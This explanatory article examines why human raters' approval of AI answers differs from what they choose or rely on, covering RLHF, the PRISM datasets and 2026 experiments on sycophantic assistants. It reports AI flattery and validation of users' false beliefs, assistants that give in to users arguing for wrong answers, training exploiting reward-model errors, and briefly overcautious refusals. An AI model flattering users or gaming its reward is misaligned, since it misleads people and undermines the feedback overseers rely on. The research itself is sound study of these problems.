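# When raters approve AI behaviour they would not choose for themselves

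## What raters are asked and what users do

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human judgements of their answers. The people who give these judgements are called *raters*. Some are paid, some vote on public websites, and some are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. A rater can approve of an answer but not want to use it, or no longer think well of it a month later. The usual examples are flattery and overcautious refusals.

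In an invented example, a woman wants to leave her job and deliver lunches to offices by subscription. In her plan, she assumes that a third of the workers in each building will sign up, and she leaves out the drivers' wages. She shows the plan to two AI assistants. The first calls it bold and well thought out and suggests names for the company. The second points out that she has no evidence for the sign-up figure and that she would lose money on every lunch once she paid the drivers. It is late and she is excited, so she gives the first answer a thumbs-up. The next morning she has to send something to the bank, and she uses the second answer to revise her plan. A month later, the bank has lent her a smaller sum on the revised plan. If asked, she would call the second answer the good one, but she uses the first assistant most evenings.

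Someone else might instead approve of the candid answer, because people are supposed to value candour, and then act on the flattering one. Findings on how often each pattern occurs depend heavily on which two of these measures a study compared.

### How judgements become training

The standard method for training a model on raters' judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers started with a model that had only learned to continue text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample requests for the model to imitate. For each request, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. These rankings supplied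 the *preference data*, records of which of two answers a rater judged better. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 records, one for each pair.

A second model, the *reward model*, is trained on these records. It takes a request and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. A wide gap between the two numbers is a confident prediction that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that such models predicted the choices of the contractors whose records they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

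In the last stage, the assistant answers fresh requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the version that learned by imitation, because too much training against the score produces answers that score well only because of the reward model's errors. No person ranks answers at this stage. If the contractors leaned towards praise in the pairs they saw, the reward model may well score praise highly even for business plans that weren't in those pairs, and training will then push the assistant towards praise.

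Developers have since varied this training process. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications, but that human feedback still plays a central part.

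### Who the raters are

In the oldest arrangement, a paid annotator plays the user. OpenAI's contractors mostly read requests that customers had typed and had to infer what each customer wanted, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged they might get wrong. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the guideline was to ask "which output would you rather receive" from a customer assistant helping with the task. The question is worded like a choice for oneself, but the contractors had no task of their own and would not use the output. The researchers also stopped asking them whether an answer was potentially harmful, because that required too much guessing about how it would later be used.

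In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers put annotators in a position closer to that of users. Crowdworkers wrote their own messages, saw two answers at each turn and picked the "more helpful and honest" one. The conversation continued from that answer, so their choice had a small consequence. The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, a fault that a user who needed the linked page would have found by clicking.

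About 20 people produced some 80% of that data. Later collections are far larger. More than 6,400 annotators worked on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open data set. Three to five of them judged each item, and each explained their judgement in a sentence or two. Having more annotators helps to average out individual taste, but it does not put any of them in the position of the person with the problem.

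The wording of the question also matters because it determines whom the annotator speaks for. Coyne distinguishes questions about company policy, where the annotator acts as an extension of the designers, from questions about what most people would find offensive, where the annotator's answer is treated as evidence of public opinion. A question about what the system should be allowed to produce gives the annotator some actual authority. None of these questions is about what the annotator would use. Coyne argues that many instructions don't specify the annotator's role, so the resulting data mix answers given in all three.

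Voters on comparison sites write their own prompts. The best known site is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and decides "which answer best fits your needs" (Arena, *How It Works*). The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes, and according to LMArena's *FAQ*, only votes on unnamed models count towards the ranking.

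Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. But the site also draws two new models after every vote, so voters never have to keep using the model they chose. Voting is optional, so the data come from people who chose to visit the site and vote, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out. In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, only about half of the roughly 24,000 conversations the researchers kept included a vote. Arena shares some of this feedback with model developers, so the votes can affect the models as well as their rankings.

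Users of a finished product have a real use for the answer, but nobody asks them a precise question about it. A thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right, or kind, or just quick. When OpenAI tests a new version on a small number of users, it looks at thumbs, choices between side-by-side answers and usage patterns. It also used thumbs as a training signal in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days for *sycophancy*, meaning agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. In the Claude records that Sharma and colleagues analysed, a thumb applies to a whole conversation, which makes it even harder to tell what the user liked.

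Lastly, an AI model can act as judge. Under the prompts reproduced in *AIR* (2025), the model acts as an "expert evaluator" and scores an answer's overall quality from 0 to 9, or scores two answers to the same request. *Constitutional AI* (2022) extended this kind of feedback to harmlessness, which Anthropic's crowdworkers had previously labelled by hand, by having a model apply written principles to the answers. Coyne observes that the principles carry the designers' preferences, while the model learns what the words mean from its training text. Model judges are cheap and quick, but they have no use of their own for the answers, and at best they imitate somebody's approval.

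### Five measures

*Approval* is a favourable rating, vote or thumbs-up, which every kind of rater above provides. *Own-use choice* means picking the answer or assistant that one will then use. The woman with the lunch plan would make such a choice if she could keep only one of the two assistants for the rest of the project. *Reliance* means acting on an answer, for example by sending the message, running the code or changing a decision. *Return* means continuing a conversation or coming back to the assistant later. A *hindsight rating* is one the rater gives after seeing what followed from the answer, which for her means after hearing from the bank.

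Published work does not consistently separate what raters are asked from what users do. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the priorities that 1,396 people stated in a survey with their ratings of 29,347 answers, and called the ratings "revealed" preferences, a term economists usually reserve for choices with consequences. Survey replies and ratings are both expressions of opinion, and neither records what anyone did with an answer. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with AI summaries of products, comes closer to separating opinion from action. Participants ranked user reviews as far more helpful to their decisions than the AI summaries, and the researchers treated what people had relied on as a separate question.

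### Which two things a study compared

At least four comparisons get called "the gap" between ratings and real preferences.

| Comparison | In the lunch-delivery case | What else could produce a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same person rating and choosing | She approves the flattering answer, then picks the candid one to work from | The rating and the choice may put different questions to her |
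| One person rating for another | A paid annotator ranks the two answers to her plan | The annotator may misread her aims or have other tastes |
| Approval now and approval later | She rates the answers that night and again after the bank replies | Ratings wander even when no news has come in |
| Return and considered endorsement | She opens the flattering assistant most evenings but would recommend the other | Habit, convenience, or no better option to hand |

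Many striking results shrink in the right-hand column. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers talk with a chatbot and rate the conversation, then had other people rate some of the same conversations as if they had been the user. The two groups' preference ratings correlated at 0.14 for conversations about emotional experiences and 0.35 for conversations about factual topics, where 1 would mean that both groups put the conversations in the same order. These figures are rough because the samples were small (50 and 46 conversations). Still, a study that compared annotators' ratings with users' choices would find a large gap here even if everyone chose what they rated highest.

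Raters sometimes reverse their choices even when they have had no outcome to learn from in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier picks, and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. So if hindsight ratings reverse a third of the original verdicts, that alone is weak evidence that hindsight changed raters' minds. The reversals would have to run mostly one way, such as from flattering answers to candid ones. Some verdicts may not express a preference at all. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

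Comparing people with themselves avoids the problem of differing tastes, but the two halves of the comparison still have to match. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that people named urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help with writing, but urgency had almost no correlation with their choices, while the effort the writing would take had a correlation of 0.597. This is a gap between people's stated reasons and their own choices, so it leaves open whether they would approve one answer and use another.

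### Why return does not settle the matter

What users do, like what they say, can be a misleading sign of whether a product helps them. This includes returning to the product, which is the behaviour a company can most easily count. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI takes daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that the product is useful enough to come back to, but also observes that less time in the product often means it worked. Both can be true, of different people. Someone who has understood her lab results may have no reason to open the assistant again that week, while someone whose business plan never improves may open it every night.

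Using an AI also changes what users prefer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to a month of daily conversations with an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who preferred a human for sharing personal matters fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. After adjustment for initial preferences, their odds of preferring an AI at the end were about three times those of people assigned impersonal topics. Yet according to the study, the support was better only when people had chosen it. If people assigned personal topics keep using the AI, they do so partly because of that month, and their continued use would look the same in a usage log as that of people the AI had helped.

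Each of the other measures can go wrong in its own way, so none can serve as the standard for judging the rest. Raters bear no consequences for approving an answer. People choose and rely on bad answers when they can't recognise them as bad. Judgments made in hindsight reflect luck as well as the quality of the advice (the bank might have refused a perfect plan), and they work only if people find out what went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave fewer thumbs-up than average to conversations that showed them following the assistant's lead in acting against their own values, often with signs of regret. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs with the assistant's encouragement got more thumbs-up than average, and most of those users kept their false beliefs.

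## Why judgements and choices differ: theory and surveys

People can approve of one option and choose another for at least four reasons. They may weigh an option's features differently when they judge it and when they choose it. An option may look better alone than it does next to a rival. Giving an opinion has no consequences for the person giving it, so people may be careless or say what they think they ought to say. And they may apply different standards when somebody else will live with the result. Psychologists worked most of this out by studying gambles, second-hand books and self-driving cars. Researchers have since tested parts of it on chatbots, and the rest applies to them only by analogy.

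### Pricing, rating and choosing

In the classic demonstration, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed students pairs of bets that would pay about the same on average. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students said which bet they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

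Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, even though someone who would rather play the safe bet ought to want more money for it. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because random errors around one true preference would have produced about as many reversals in the other direction, and 83% of the students never made that opposite reversal.

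Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but don't adjust enough for a bet they will probably lose. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number, and can compare the chances of winning. A second experiment, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets, fits this account. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more students chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82 across the pairs), but this had no such effect on their prices. The size of the long shot's prize affected their prices but not their choices.

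The gambling research on prices doesn't show that people's ratings of AI answers will diverge from what they use. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the chances of winning. Only prices depended mainly on the amounts. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer 80 out of 100 isn't converting it into dollars, so the best-known reversal in the literature is weak evidence about whether she would also pick that answer to work from.

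A second line of research is more closely related. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choosing with *matching*, in which people see two options with one number missing, such as a price, and fill in the number that would make the options equally good. Important attributes count for more in choosing than in matching, which psychologists call the prominence effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extended the comparison to other ways of asking. People were most likely to favour the option that was better on the most important attribute when they chose, less likely when they used rating scales, and least likely when they matched.

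If that holds for AI answers, choices should favour whatever people care about most, and ratings should favour it a bit less. A user who cares most about being right would choose a candid answer over a flattering one more often than her ratings suggest, and a user who cares most about encouragement would do so less often than hers suggest.

### Side by side and alone

A student in the gambling experiments said that a bet's worth to him changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, isolated this effect by keeping the question the same and changing only what people could see. He asked 116 students to imagine they were music students looking for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries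 and others saw only one, and all of them said what they would pay for what they saw.

According to the essay site Read the Sequences, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. Those who saw both offered $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one. The difference between the two single-dictionary groups could have been chance (p = 0.1), but the change between seeing one and seeing both was much too large to be chance (p < 0.001).

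Hsee's explanation is that most students have no idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they do know that a torn cover is bad. When they see one dictionary, they judge it by its cover, and when they see two, they can easily judge the number of entries too. He then used this idea to predict what salaries 112 students would offer a programmer. The students offered more to a candidate with high grades when they saw one candidate alone, but tended to offer more to one who had written 70 programs instead of 10 when they saw both. They also said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

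The woman with the lunch-delivery plan could run into the same problem. She can tell at once that the flattering answer is warm, but she can't easily tell that it leaves out the drivers' wages unless the other answer is next to it and mentions them. So she might give the flattering answer a thumbs-up when she reads it alone, but vote against it on a comparison site.

But side-by-side comparison can make a small difference look large, as Hsee and Zhang (2004) show in *Distinction Bias*. People often choose between options side by side and then live with only one of them. In one study, 249 students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems. Those who compared several outcomes predicted their happiness at 3.34 out of 9 with 80 buyers and 8.54 with 240. Those who considered a single outcome gave 7.14 for 80 buyers and 7.86 for 240, a difference that could easily be chance. In the same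 way, a voter might prefer the slightly longer of two answers even though a user who read only the shorter one would have been just as content.

Comparing options side by side helps people when it exposes a fault that will matter in use, but misleads them when it exaggerates a difference that won't. All of these experiments concerned imaginary purchases and events, so applying their findings to chatbots is an analogy. The two large studies of chatbot preferences described below can't test whether the analogy holds, because both showed participants competing answers together.

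### Answers that cost nothing

The students who priced bets in the first gambling experiment knew they would never play them. *Hypothetical bias* is economists' term for the difference between what people say when a choice is hypothetical and what they do when it has real consequences. Some of this bias comes from inattention, but some may push answers in one direction, if people say they want candour because they think they should.

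Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran a version with money. They trained 14 students individually, let them see every bet three times, reminded them of their earlier answers and asked for a final, binding decision. Then they played the bets on a roulette wheel and paid out up to $8. Reversals became less common. When students had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time, compared with 83% when the bets were imaginary. Six of the 14 did so every time. The drop may not be due to the money, since there were only 14 students and they also had more training and more chances to reconsider.

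Afterwards the researchers interviewed 11 of the students and tried to talk them out of their inconsistent answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after hearing how a trader could keep taking points from them by selling them one bet, swapping it for the other and buying that back for less. Two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers were how they felt. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the same kind of reversal among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

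Real stakes may shrink the difference between the answers that two ways of asking produce, but there is no reason to expect them to remove it. Thumbs-up ratings and surveys have no real stakes, and one possible remedy is to make payment depend on the answer.

### Cars for other people

The best-known evidence that people approve of one thing and want another for themselves is about self-driving cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 US residents. Participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and received 25 cents per survey. They read about a car that could not avoid killing someone and said what it should do.

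In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% said it would be more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. A second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with somebody else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. Among those who imagined a family member, the median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice both passengers and 50 for a car that would protect them, even though they still thought the sacrifice was moral.

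The fourth survey most clearly separates other people's cars from one's own. Each of 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for how moral each program was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars having it, and once for how likely they were to buy a car that had it. A program that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars, and 33 for a car they would buy.

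In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for a law requiring such sacrifices was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it.

Later writers have questioned how far this goes. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) argues that *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* is mostly about cars with families in them. It says that participants who imagined themselves alone still slightly preferred to buy the car that minimised casualties, and that most cars carry only their driver. This is not a full answer, because the fourth survey found a drop without mentioning any family. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) suggests that participants may have answered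 the various questions differently because the surveys told them too little about the casualty-minimising option. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), people drove a virtual car, and their decisions mostly fitted the rule of saving the greater number. That supports what people told Bonnefon and colleagues about morality, but it doesn't show which car they would buy.

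A more basic limit is that the six surveys did not observe any purchases. Participants gave one opinion about what is moral and another about what they would buy, so the surveys show that approval depends on whose car the question is about, but not what people would actually buy.

The analogy with chatbots is also loose. A car that sacrifices its passenger to save strangers gives everyone a reason to want such cars on the road but to ride in another kind. Most AI answers affect mainly the person who asked. If flattery harms the lunch-delivery woman, she gains nothing by wanting candour for others and flattery for herself. Refusals fit the analogy better, because a person may want assistants to turn down strangers' dangerous requests but answer all of her own. Numaya and colleagues compared chatbot users' ratings with outsiders' ratings, which did involve judging on someone else's behalf.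 But the comparison measured how well outsiders could guess what a user had liked, and wrong guesses don't show that the outsiders applied a different standard.

### How use can rise while benefit falls

Watching what people do, like asking their opinions, can mislead a company even when its only motive is to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, comparing the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl.

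Their model describes a person who opens an app and consumes a series of items, such as posts or videos. She has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item in front of her, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective side's preferences as what she really wants. That is an assumption of the model and they don't try to prove it. Four numbers determine what happens:

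- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective side, as long as that side is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her reflective side wants to go on.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

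A visit then has two phases. Until her reflective side has had enough, she gets through 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she would like to leave, but she can't do so until an item fails to hook her. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of them gives her nothing and costs her *W*, the time she could have spent elsewhere. Adding the phases together gives the expected benefit and the expected length of a visit:

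benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness makes a user's visit longer and less beneficial. If the expected benefit is negative, she foresees this on reflection and doesn't open the app.

Suppose an item is worth 2 to her, her time is worth 1, and *q* is 0.8. The table shows what happens if the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

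| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company can see the middle column but not the right one, so each change seems to be an improvement until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if moreishness is the only thing a company can vary, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

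If the company had instead kept *p* at 0 and raised *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 by making its content interesting for longer, her visits would again have grown from 5 items to 10, but her benefit would also have grown from 5 to 10. The company can't tell from visit lengths alone which of these has happened.

Moreishness isn't always bad in the model, because the items that keep people consuming are sometimes also worth more to them. If an item's value in this example is 2 + 0.8*p* instead of 2, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the visit from 5 items to 6 and raises the benefit from 5 to 6. As *p* rises further, her visits keep getting longer but her benefit shrinks, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9 and she consumes between 13 and 14 items.

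Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about social media, so treating a chatbot's replies as items in a feed is an analogy. The lunch-delivery woman could plausibly stay for another round of praise after she has got what she came for, but her example doesn't give a value for *p*. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how the visit will go, so coming back is a sign of benefit, even though staying longer isn't. Explaining why someone returns every evening to an assistant that does her no good would require adding something to the model, such as a habit that grows with use or a mistaken belief that the assistant is helping.

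### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

Evidence on chatbots themselves comes largely from PRISM, a public data set collected from 1,500 participants in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants first marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Each then held up to seven conversations with chatbots. At the start of a conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer. The conversation continued with the model they rated highest, so a rating was also a choice with a small consequence.

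Chen and colleagues asked whether people's ratings followed their stated priorities. When stating these priorities, participants gave average scores of 89.6 to being helpful and relevant, 88.7 to being factual and informative, and 80.5 to being safe. Reflecting their own values came last, at 54.2. Chen and colleagues then measured twelve features of each answer's text and estimated how many rating points were associated with each feature, comparing only answers to the same message.

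Length mattered most, although the survey had not included it. An answer one standard deviation longer (a typical amount of variation among answers to the same message) scored 5.56 points higher out of 100. Relevance to the message added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the score by 2.14 points. Cautious phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), although participants had rated safety as highly important.

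People here seem to say they value one thing and reward another. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the people who cared most about a quality also rewarded it most. They had picked a text feature to stand for each of seven qualities, such as cautious phrases for safety and the density of numbers and capitalised words for factual content. Participants who put more weight than others on a quality gave the matching feature only 0.09 extra points on average, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Helpfulness was the clearest exception, as people who rated it as more important gave more credit to answers that stuck to the message they had sent.

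But these features are poor stand-ins. A medical answer full of warnings may be dangerous, and one with many numbers may get them all wrong. The features also had little to do with what participants perceived. The density of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people found an answer, and length predicted this better. So people may have rewarded longer answers partly because they seemed more informative, a quality people had said they wanted.

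Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure. For each of the 21 models, they calculated how strong other participants had found its answers on factuality, creativity, safety and other qualities. On this measure, stated priorities did match ratings. People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it, with an average effect of 0.93 points. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average effect was −0.06, so the match wasn't just due to everyone liking the better models.

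Much of the apparent mismatch, then, came from how the researchers had measured the qualities. People's priorities did affect their ratings, but much less than length did. Models that seemed good in one way also tended to seem good in the others, which makes the seven qualities hard to separate. Participants judged these qualities only for the answers they had already picked as the best, and nobody checked whether the answers that seemed factual were true.

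Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% for shorter ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length in their ratings, even in later conversations. Their relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this, and stated priorities did not help predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model with no information about the individual predicted 65.8% of these comparisons correctly. Adding what people had written in other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and using a better general model raised it by 1.11.

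### The same people two years later

Changes of mind about AI probably don't explain why stated priorities predict so little. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the PRISM participants and showed them the descriptions they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave. Although the share using chatbots daily had risen from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3%, 92% agreed that their description still reflected what they wanted.

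Each participant compared four versions of Llama, an open model, without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary version. Another was trained further on the ratings of everyone in PRISM, and a third was trained to also take account of that participant's own ratings. The last had no extra training but received a written description of the participant. Participants typed a message and picked the best of the four answers. They then talked with all four versions for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each version, up to $10, though they did not actually pay.

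A direct test on chatbots found that, on average, the form of the question didn't change the order in which four versions ranked. In first picks, ratings and subscription prices, the version trained on the participant's own ratings came first, followed by the one trained on everyone's ratings, the ordinary version and the one with a written description. The top version scored 5.78 points higher than the ordinary one in ratings and 43 cents a week higher in price.

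Individual people were less consistent. Participants ranked their highest-rated version first only 68.8% of the time, although they rated and ranked the same conversations in the same sitting. Ratings and subscription prices agreed on the favourite 72.3% of the time. So asking people to price a chatbot seems to have changed their verdicts no more than asking them to rank it. In the gambling experiments, prices and choices differed far more, and in one consistent direction. This may be because a bet includes a sum of money that people can use as a starting point for a price, and a chatbot doesn't.

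Kirk and colleagues also recorded which version people wrote to first and how much they typed to each. These records matched people's stated favourites only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four. This is weak evidence that people don't use what they approve, because participants had to talk to all four versions, and someone may type more to a chatbot because it keeps misunderstanding them. Writing to one version first also doesn't show that someone relies on it. Kirk and colleagues call preference judgements "cheap" and recommend that later studies attach real consequences to them.

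They also tested how well an AI model can stand in for a particular person. They gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and the participant's own four conversations, and asked it to rank the versions as that person would. Its rankings nearly matched the versions' overall popularity, but it picked the individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for people's own ratings. When GPT-4o played the participant and held the conversations itself, it picked the favourite 32.3% of the time, and it ranked whichever version came first in its instructions highest in 44.9% of cases. Human participants ranked the version in the first position highest 24.1% of the time, about what chance would produce.

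Finally, Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score the answers for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10, to see which traits people had been rewarding. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point for specificity was associated with 4.88 more rating points, and each extra point for sycophancy with 2.25. People approved of flattery, though less than of concrete, tailored answers. Versions trained on PRISM ratings scored about half a point higher on both traits than versions without that training. The links between traits and ratings are associations from conversations that differed in many other ways, and none of the participants had to act on what the chatbots told them.

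## Experiments on flattering answers

Kirk and colleagues could show only that flattery was correlated with higher ratings. Experimenters can isolate the effect of flattery by comparing otherwise identical assistants, one with hidden instructions to agree with the user and one with different instructions. Researchers published at least five such studies in 2026. People generally preferred a flattering assistant to one that criticised them or stayed neutral. But when researchers made an ordinary assistant more flattering, people liked it no better, and in one large experiment they liked it slightly less.

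### Flattery against criticism

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds of messages. Each participant used one of two versions of the assistant, which either affirmed what the person had done or disapproved of it.

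People given the affirming version rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 0.61 points higher, an increase of about 13%. They also had more trust in its competence and integrity. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return but did not track whether anyone did.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, the forum's readers had decided that the poster had. Participants read a reply that either defended the behaviour or agreed with the forum, and in both experiments they again preferred the defence. In one, Cheng and colleagues also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. This made almost no difference to the ratings, so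 people seem to have liked being told they were right more than they liked a friendly tone. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, and those participants rated it higher.

Many participants may not have noticed the flattery. According to *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a Stanford article about the research, people judged the two kinds of assistant equally objective. The models rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user described pretending to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend, a model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. Someone who rates that answer highly may do so because it seems fair.

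*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. They had 438 people pick a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. The first validated the person's view of the problem, the second challenged it, and the third was a popular model with no extra instructions. People who used the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again than people who used the challenging one.

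Yet the people who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. Lee mentions no test of how much they learned, and people may write more just because they have to defend themselves. Still, if a company had asked these people to rate their chatbots, which one scored higher would have depended on whether they were rating enjoyment or learning.

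People can rate a critical AI lower even when the subject isn't personal. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, while staying respectful. The second version was the ordinary model, and the other two had instructions to flatter mildly or strongly. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model.

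The objective version was also by far the most reliable under pressure. Naveed and Fain tested the four versions with a simulated user who keeps arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the strongly flattering version. On general knowledge questions without that pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%.

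The participants never saw these test results, and discussing the four-day week gave them little chance to find out which version would give in to a false claim, so the experiment does not show that people prefer an inaccurate assistant. Naveed and Fain make this point. They also acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistants' manner as well as their opinions, so people may have objected to the way the objective version disagreed. Warmth made little difference in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which is some evidence against this explanation. But a warm reply can still be tactless, and none of these experiments compared tactful with blunt criticism.

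### Choosing after trying the alternatives

In all of these experiments, people judged an assistant without trying the alternatives. As with Hsee's music dictionaries, they might change their minds if they saw the options together. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people compare three assistants, labelled only as models A, B and C. Each person described a personal situation and had a three-round conversation about it with each assistant. One agreed with the person and supported their views. Another presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the third questioned the person's views and offered counterarguments.

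Participants then said which assistant they would most want to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The other 227 split fairly evenly between the neutral and challenging assistants. The result did not depend on which assistant people had tried first, and it did not detectably depend on what they had talked about.

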